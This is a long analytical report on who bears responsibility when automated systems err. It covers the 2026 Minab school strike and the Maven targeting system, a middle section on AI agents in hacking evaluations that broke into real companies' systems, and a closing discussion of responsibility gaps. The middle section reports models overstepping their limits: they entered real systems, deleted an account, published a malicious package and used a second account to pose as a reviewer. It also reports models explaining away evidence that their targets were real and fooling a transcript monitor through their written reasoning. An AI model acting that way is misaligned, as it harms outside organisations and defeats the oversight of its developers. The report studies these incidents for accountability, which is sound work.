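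### What is known about the strike

The evidence that the US fired the missiles is strong. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, cites fragments consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles and a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base on the same day. The US is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that within a week the military's own damage assessment also indicated that the US was responsible.

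The US government has not formally accepted this. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump said in June that he didn't think it was the US. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been the cause, but he also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be AI-generated.

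Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission gives the same two figures. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths in the first days, but in April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the toll to 156, including 120 pupils and a fetus. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives a higher figure of at least 175, and Cohen cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. The count by name is the most reliable, although Airwars had to compile it from a distance because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out.

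Accounts of the attack also differ. The UN mission counted two missiles, while Just Security counted three. Just Security puts the strike between 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., but a teacher who survived remembered the first missile hitting at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

### A school on a former base

The building stopped being part of the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside the compound, and images from three years later show a fence and a separate entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security adds that the watchtowers had been removed, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls decorated in blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website and its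 years of activity online.

This is a simple form of concept drift. The input, a building at certain coordinates, had stayed the same, but its correct label changed from military to civilian.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. A US official similarly told AP (2026) that an analyst had identified the building as a school but that word had not spread sufficiently between agencies. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

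The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the satellite imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and would already have shown the fence, so newer images might have made no difference unless somebody had also asked what the building was for.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. A more automated replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

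### From a database entry to an approved strike

According to the former officers interviewed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the military treated the naval base as a "deliberate" target, meaning one chosen in advance. Such a target goes through roughly five steps, by their account and The Decoder's.

1. Analysts, mainly at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, study a site and enter it in a database, often years before any war.
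2. CENTCOM keeps a list of possible targets in its region, which military lawyers examine.
3. As a campaign approaches, planners decide which targets to strike first and with which weapons. They now do much of this work in Maven.
4. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at the targets again. Commanders can also ask for "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind an entry.
5. A commander approves the strike.

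After the first step, an entry can go unexamined for a long time. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said analysts may not look at it again until somebody considers a strike. The later steps are therefore the main protection against an entry that was once correct but no longer is.

Maven combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. It can suggest targets and help staff rank them. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

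Accounts of Maven's part in the Minab strike have changed since March. Gizmodo reported then that officials considered AI an "unlikely" cause, and Albergotti wrote that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones such as a naval base. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, the investigation found that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

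The two accounts are largely compatible. Human analysts had made the entry years earlier, and nobody had corrected it. Maven could then have turned that entry into a recommendation without anyone rechecking the building. Just Security had warned in March that such a tool might have "laundered" an old error by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence.

### The checks that could have found the school

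Several checks could have revealed the mistake. The table shows what reportedly happened to each one.

| Check | What reportedly happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the target database | The analyst's note from 2019 never reached it | The Decoder |
| Warnings that an entry was old | Senior commanders bypassed them | Cohen |
| Optional target vetting | It is unclear whether anyone requested it | The Decoder |
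| Review in the last 24 to 48 hours | It is unclear whether reviewers asked for a comparison of old and new images | Albergotti |
| Legal review | Lawyers who relied on the DIA's label could not have found the error | Just Security |
| Assessment by civilian-harm specialists | They did not assess the site | EconoTimes |
| List of protected sites | It was out of date | AP |

The civilian-harm specialists were part of a programme that the Pentagon created under President Biden, after a 2019 law required it to reduce civilian casualties. According to Michigan Public (2026), they helped commanders make sure that targets were military and contributed to "no-strike" lists of places such as schools and religious sites. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by 90%. Talking Points Memo reports that CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of posts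 for the Iran campaign.

These cuts probably removed a check that had a fair chance of finding the school, but they do not explain the whole failure, because the analyst's note had gone astray years earlier. Wes Bryant, who joined the programme in 2024, told AP that it was common knowledge at the Pentagon that the no-strike list was out of date, and that the cuts stopped work to update it. Bryant lost his job in the cuts, according to ProPublica, so he has reason to be critical.

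The bypassed warnings are the most serious item in the table. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders had seen warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to the sources, the commanders approved strikes anyway for the sake of "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published anything that confirms or refutes their account.

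### What a human approval is worth

A person's approval protects against a wrong entry only if that person has some information that did not come from the entry. Suppose ten targets on a list are out of date and three people review every target. If each reviewer independently catches half of the errors, an average of 1.25 will remain (10 × ½ × ½ × ½). If all three rely on the same database entry for each target, and nothing in the entries hints at a problem, all ten errors will remain, however careful the reviewers are.

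An approval under those conditions mainly confirms that the strike makes sense if the entry is correct. An officer who saw "naval facility" on the screen, with no date, could consider the choice of weapon and the danger to people nearby and still have no reason to suspect that a school was there. Albergotti similarly writes that the reviewers had little reason for doubt unless they compared old images with new ones. An officer blamed for the whole failure would be a moral crumple zone.

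If Cohen's sources are right, however, the people in charge knew that their data were old and that they had not checked them, though they may not have known that this building was a school. The commanders who chose to go ahead would then be more to blame than an officer who saw no warning.

In trading-rule terms, these warnings were soft blocks, which a user can dismiss. A hard block would have kept any entry without a recent check off the strike list until somebody confirmed the site's current use. Commanders might object that this would have delayed the campaign. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. If a large share of the entries carried warnings, the warnings did little to help users identify the dangerous ones.

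But checking the targets need not have taken long. Maven reportedly suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. If comparing each one with a recent image and searching for it online took half an hour, a team of 50 could have finished in ten hours. The US and Israel chose when to start the war, so they could have done this beforehand. The check might still have missed the school, because the painted walls look more obvious in hindsight than they were, but the school's website would have been hard to misread.

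Commanders could also have postponed the strikes on unverified sites. CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Washington Post (2026), so leaving one building for later would have had little effect on the campaign. Postponing every entry that carried a warning could have had a much larger effect, depending on how many there were, but the published accounts don't include that number.

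Maven's speed made these choices harder. According to Bloomberg's sources, it cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Staff could spend the time saved on verification, but they would also have more targets to verify. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that people may come to rely too much on a machine's output and cut short their own review.

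### The duty to verify, and to cancel

In the law of armed conflict, the main text on checking targets and stopping attacks is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". Under Article 52, a target's status depends on the circumstances at the time, so a description that was correct in 2013 does not justify an attack in 2026. If there is doubt about a place such as a school, attackers must presume that it is civilian.

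The US is not a party to the protocol, but Just Security describes the duties in Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The US applies a good-faith test, under which an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably and sincerely believed that the target was military. American doctrine limits what counts as reasonable, because it requires current target data and instructs officers to review all sources of intelligence instead of accepting a label from earlier records.

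What is "feasible" depends on the time and resources available. A patrol under fire may have seconds to decide, but the planners of the Minab strike were targeting a fixed building whose conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. Just Security therefore finds it hard to reconcile the use of years-old intelligence with a duty to do everything feasible. It treats a failure to verify as a separate violation from hitting a school.

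The duty to cancel depends heavily on the duty to verify, because a fact may never become apparent if nobody looks for it. One analyst knew of the school in 2019, but on the evidence so far, the people who planned the strike did not. Australia's employment department had a similar problem because its policy staff and lawyers each knew part of what they needed to know. An organisation can hold the information that should stop a decision even when nobody is in a position to act on it.

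It is unclear whether anyone could have stopped the attack after the first missile. Just Security cites reports that the principal then moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. This sequence implies a gap of at least some minutes, in which somebody might have reassessed the target. But the surviving teacher estimated the gap at less than a minute, which would leave no realistic time to do so. The phone calls do not establish how long the gap was, because AP found that staff had already begun calling parents when they heard that bombs were falling on Tehran. If the military programmed the later missiles in advance, the last chance to cancel them came before the first one hit.

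### Who is to blame

Crootof, a law professor, blames the Pentagon, not AI. She compares Minab with the US strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. The US called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". Just Security also cites the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly caused by an outdated map. These precedents show that a military can attack the wrong target without AI. Shanahan, who helped bring AI into the armed forces, also holds the command responsible and told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence.

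Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which Maven worked as designed and passed on a mistake from a government database. But it leaves open whether a program that recommends targets should also have checked the age of its information. Palantir and the military have since added features of this kind, which suggests that they were possible.

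Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision in this case. Neither claim conflicts with the published evidence. But a human decision is a weak safeguard if the person had only the software's recommendation and the old label to go on. Amodei's uncertainty also shows how little a supplier may know about how its model is used once another company has built it into a military system.

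The sharpest legal disagreement is over whether the strike was a war crime. On 17 September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that it was, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Just Security had doubted this in March. The planners aimed at the building they hit, but under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would have to prove that they intended to attack a civilian object. Planners who believed, even carelessly, that the school was a naval facility would not have had that intention. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also says that a war crime requires wilful conduct, but adds that an indiscriminate attack can qualify.

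Before CNN reported the bypassed warnings, Just Security wrote that a case against commanders was unlikely to succeed unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassified building. The reported warnings come closer to that standard but do not meet it, because they were about old data in general.

It suggests that a prosecution would have better prospects under American military law, which makes dereliction of duty a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to carry it out, even if only through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. But the offence applies only to service members, not to civilian officials or software companies. Prosecutors would also have to link the failure to a particular person, and The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on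 School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reported in March that investigators did not yet know who had failed to verify the data.

### Changes since the strike, and the unpublished inquiry

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

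These changes address the right problem, and an automatic comparison with public maps or websites might well have found this school. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an error it flags could remain there and reappear in another system. More warnings will also not help much if commanders are still free to bypass them, as they reportedly did in February.

The Pentagon's handling of the inquiry has made the strike harder to assess. It assigned the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted findings in April, but CENTCOM then kept them for further examination. Cohen's sources said the military had also not ordered the DIA's usual full intelligence review, partly to avoid embarrassment. An earlier DIA review had contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director had lost his job. Another US official told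 Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review.

In July, senators demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Minab strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its actions in less than a month. By 26 November, nearly nine months after the Minab strike, it had still not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

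## AI agents in security tests, 2026: simulated targets that were real

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. In most of these tests, the developers had intended every target to be simulated. Some of the models came across repeated signs that their surroundings were not as described, and occasionally wrote that down, whereas the officers who approved the Minab strike may have had only an old label to go on.

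The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which Anthropic examines four cases involving its Claude models. Each model was working as an agent, choosing and carrying out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. Its task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

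### Four incidents at Anthropic

| Model | Date | What it did | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Entered a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's data | The model used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | April or later | Entered a real company's system, downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
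| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Unreleased research model | April or later | Entered one company's systems and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular stopped any of these runs, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI announced a similar one on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, when it saw signs that some models might have reached the internet. It identified three incidents the next day, notified Irregular and began contacting the affected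 organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. Its automated search missed the January incident, which was discovered in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic halted its tests on suspicion, whereas Australia's employment department had waited ten months for legal advice. But halting them could only prevent new incidents, because the earlier runs had already finished.

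The open connection was there from the start, but other conditions changed during two of the runs. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. In both cases the task became impossible but the instruction to complete it remained, and the model looked for the flag elsewhere. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that someone can register a real website under a name that a test designer invented, so an exercise that was safe when Irregular wrote it may not stay safe.

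### What the models noted, and how they discounted it

Anthropic relied mainly on the reasoning that the models write out between actions. That text may not fully reflect how a model chooses its actions, so "noted" and "concluded" can only describe what the model wrote.

Mythos 5 reached the internet early in its run and decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so that the fictional company would install it. While trying to register, it wrote that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof of staging. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, it treated them as scripted parts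 of the exercise.

To test whether the model could have recognised the evidence, Anthropic showed each result from the run, without its context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

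Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The model still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

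The research model did more to check whether it was on the real internet. It ran tests and reasoned at length, but concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Separate copies of the model rated 66% of its evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% in its own reasoning at the time.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target and the test machine could connect to it. In replays, the model questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic's researchers asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not.

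The early version of Opus 4.6 also assumed that whatever it could reach belonged to the exercise, but it had first tried to give up when its target became unreachable. It used a command meant to end the task, which failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

### Why Anthropic called the conduct misaligned

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's conduct and what its developers intend). It said the models had, "arguably reasonably", believed what the prompt told them. By September the company had changed its mind, and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what the models had written.

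Anthropic now attributes the conduct to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Both faults can occur without deception, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between models and no goal beyond finding the flag.

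Anthropic had given the models false information, which explains well what they believed at first. It is a less convincing defence of Mythos 5's later conduct, which included searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that it needed for an account. In the replays, making the model much more likely to doubt the false belief did not make it much less likely to continue, as it should have if that belief had been the whole cause. Certainty that the belief was false did stop the upload.

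The assessment has limits. Anthropic was investigating its own product, and it used AI models to classify most of the replies. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

### Who was responsible for what

Irregular built the environment with the open connection and chose the fictional company name that matched a real web address. Its background check missed the match. Irregular says the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and because hacking tests normally fill the logs with suspicious activity. It disabled the affected exercise, reviewed its logs and says it made sure the affected parties were notified. In its summary, Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario.

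Anthropic had several chances to prevent the harm. It wrongly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and it set no limits on where they could search. It ran the models without its usual misuse filters, which is standard in such tests but makes containment more important. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had ended.

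Anthropic was also responsible for how it had trained the models. It made two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The second was trained without those tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second, partly because weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy and partly because employees found the second version more usable. It now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, extra training on such tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is best.

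The owners of the systems had no part in the tests. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Irregular says the website with the matching name lacked several common security measures. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that basic security measures still decide the outcome of such attacks. Better security might well have kept the models out, but its absence does not make the owners responsible for another company's test, and they could not have known that one was under way. PyPI's automatic checks limited the damage by removing the malicious package within an hour.

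None of the four incidents would have happened without the open connection, but it would have done little harm if the models had stopped at the first real system. Irregular shares responsibility for the connection with Anthropic, which could have checked it. Anthropic alone is responsible for the models' conduct. In its July report, Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it were solely responsible. It was working with the organisations it had reached to repair the damage, but neither of its two incident reports mentions compensation.

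Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR can read the transcripts and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. This allows much more scrutiny than a company's own account would, but the published terms don't let METR impose consequences, which Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

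### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Irregular's tests also led to incidents at the other three companies. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told it on 29 July that a model had broken into a real website, mistaking it for the fictional target. OpenAI published an account of the incident six days later.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's system. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026), but *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's initial statement as very brief and vague. Irregular replied that the incidents had involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (Semafor, *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

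Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July and did not think it had to tell the public. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said its model caused no harm and stopped each time it identified the company as real. The models reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

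In the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI had intended to restrict internet access, but its models broke through the restriction. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts this with the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic. During an internal test in July, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI says the models were trying to get the test's solutions. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began containing it before OpenAI disclosed anything. As redress, OpenAI helped to investigate and gave Hugging Face access to OpenAI's models to strengthen the platform's defences.

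The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in tests that began on 25 July. In its prompt, the institute named the networks that the models could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In 122 test attempts, it found 19 cases of unauthorised action, two involving an OpenAI model and most of the others involving Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. Anthropic's finding of no concealment covers only its own four incidents. The institute says the attempts failed and it knows of no real-world harm.

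On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. Unlike the runs in Anthropic's four incidents, this activity ended because people intervened, though only on the fourth day.

The problem was later found outside security tests too. Willison records that OpenAI agents doing research tasks had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis. In October an OpenAI executive said staff could now stop training immediately if a model used the internet in ways it was not supposed to.

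### Should an agent stop itself?

In the earlier cases, people or separate monitoring systems had to notice that conditions had changed. An agent may be able to notice the change itself.

1. The agent has evidence that its conditions are not as stated, and no person is likely to see that evidence in time.
2. The agent can recognise what the evidence means.
3. If the evidence is right, carrying on could seriously harm outsiders.
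4. Stopping, or asking a person, costs little by comparison.
5. Developers should build agents to avoid serious harm when they can do so cheaply, so they should build them to stop or ask.

The conclusion is about what developers must do. It leaves open whether an agent can owe a duty or deserve blame, which is part of the debate about responsibility gaps.

The incidents support the first and third premises. The second holds only in part, since copies of Mythos 5 recognised evidence that the model had explained away mid-task. The fourth depends on the developer, who must give an agent a working way to stop if they expect it to stop. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and told it that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to stop but could not.

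An agent does not need to be certain that its target is real before it stops. Let p be the probability that the target is real, H the harm of attacking a real one, and L the loss from abandoning a simulated exercise. On average, stopping is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L. In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated the probability at 5%, so it should have stopped if a real attack would do more than 19 times as much harm as losing a test run. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. Even at 1%, stopping would be better if the harm were more than 99 times the loss, and a malicious package on a public repository could easily do that much harm. When researchers asked the model this kind of question, it stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

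Real targets were very rare, so most stops would be false alarms, even with a careful agent. Anthropic initially found that six of its 141,006 runs had entered real systems. An agent that stopped in 90% of runs with real targets and 2% of the others would have made about five useful stops and 2,800 needless ones. Each needless stop could also make a model look less capable of hacking than it is, which defeats the purpose of the test. An agent that has learned to stop may also do so to avoid hard work. In Mythos 5's training, 18.6% of the episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning involved an invented excuse for giving up.

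This objection is a good one against stopping at every doubt, but weaker against asking before a harmful action outside the named target. One person could answer 2,800 questions in about 235 hours, at five minutes each. Keeping up would be difficult if many agents asked at once, as with Waymo's backlog.

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses it is in a simulation is usually right, and it may learn to assume this whenever it is unsure. In 150 simulated hacking exercises per model, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. A rule to stop when the target is real would not restrain an agent that always thinks it is in a test.

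A rule that depends on permission is safer. In replays of Opus 4.7's run, evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model acted against it. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut that rate from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. Anthropic now tells evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that the model has no access. The instruction still applies if the model does have access.

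Instructions can lose their effect within a few turns. A reminder of which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The British test had also named systems that were out of bounds.

If agents are supposed to stop themselves, a company may treat an agent's good conduct as a reason to do less. Google said one reason it didn't tell the public was that its model had stopped on its own, although by then the model had entered three companies' systems. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured in July that the research model had stopped on its own. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If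 they were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

Building agents that can stop themselves is therefore worthwhile, but someone else must also be able to stop them. Anthropic has since added live monitors. If an agent tries to leave the test environment, they block the attempt, end the task and alert a person. A monitor has to assess the situation independently, or it can repeat the agent's mistake, like the Minab reviewers, who may have relied on the same database entry. Anthropic tried an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. Based on the model's written reasoning, the monitor concluded that the targets were simulated, and it flagged about 1% of the actions. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about half.

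## Who is responsible when nobody stops the system

Some philosophers argue that when certain machines do harm, nobody deserves blame. Anthropic could promise to approach its repairs as if it were solely responsible, whether or not any of its employees deserved blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer explains in the manual what a machine will do, and so hands control of it to the operator. If someone burns down their house with a candle that was burning normally, they are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle exploded.

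Machines that learn while in use disrupt this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a business meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do that. Its manufacturer could not have predicted what it would learn in that building, and could not have designed it to avoid mistakes, because it improves by trial and error.

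1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a machine learns and acts by itself, nobody has both control and foresight over what it does.
3. So when such a machine does harm, nobody deserves blame.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He considers a weapon that attacks people who are surrendering. Its programmers meant it to choose its own targets, its commander could not predict the choice, and punishing the weapon is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias expects societies to keep using learning machines because machines with fixed rules cannot do the same work, so he wants new moral and legal ways of dealing with the harm.

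### Control over the output and control over the switch

None of the six cases clearly involves a machine that kept learning while in use. Knight's router and the Australian welfare software followed rules that people had written and could read. The sepsis model, Cruise's cars and the Claude models had learned from data, but their developers had trained them before putting them to use. Matthias describes one difficulty that fits the Claude incidents. A software agent acts out of its creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault much later, as Anthropic did when it discovered a January intrusion in August. But Anthropic could have watched those runs as they happened, and it now watches such runs.

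"Control" can also mean either controlling each thing a machine does or controlling only whether it runs. Matthias shows at most that people are losing the first kind. A hospital that cannot predict which patient will set off an alert can still switch the alert off, and this second kind of control is the one that matters when a process continues after conditions change. Matthias's rule for ordinary machines is that whoever puts a machine to work accepts responsibility for it as long as it works as specified, which suggests that the deployer should use the switch. The sepsis alert and the welfare software both worked as specified. The rule is too simple for a system bought from a provider, since the provider may know much better than the deployer when the specification has stopped being suitable, but it does make someone responsible.

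Speed is an exception, because nobody could have intervened in the fraction of a second before Cruise's car moved off with a woman underneath it. The usual reply traces blame to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have decided not to drive. Matthias accepts a version of this in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings, though he calls that a different point and doubts that a safer lift was always available. At Cruise, the earlier choice was to let a car move after a collision before anyone had checked what it had hit.

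Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice works only if that choice was bad given what the person could have known then. The engineers who left Power Peg on Knight's servers in 2003 could hardly have foreseen that colleagues would move its counter two years later and reuse its flag in 2012. Several people made small mistakes, but no one person is to blame for the whole loss. Trystan Goetze, in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, describes the same difficulty in large teams, where each contribution may be too small to justify more than a small share of responsibility. This explains the difficulty of assigning blame at Knight better than machine learning does, and the same difficulty would have arisen in a large organisation without any software.

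People who cannot predict a particular error may still know that errors will occur. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for some rules about what a language model may write, no filter can block everything forbidden and allow everything permitted. The paper concludes that this does not release anyone from responsibility, because people who know a safeguard is imperfect can decide in advance which errors to tolerate and who may suspend the system.

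### Responsibility without blame

Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody may still have to act or pay. Goetze compares developers and deployers to parents, who cannot fully control or predict what a child does but are still expected to apologise, explain and clean up afterwards. On this view, people's professional roles connect them to the systems they build or run, so they should take responsibility for those systems' mistakes and replace any system whose decisions they cannot explain at all.

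This proposal has a weakness: it relies on people being willing to take responsibility. An organisation that does not feel responsible for its software will not apologise for it, and only a law or a contract can compel it to. Roles are more useful when they come with specific tasks. A hospital manager who skips a scheduled review of an alarm has failed at something within her control, even though she could not have predicted any single false alarm. An organisation can therefore close part of the responsibility gap in advance by assigning people to review its systems.

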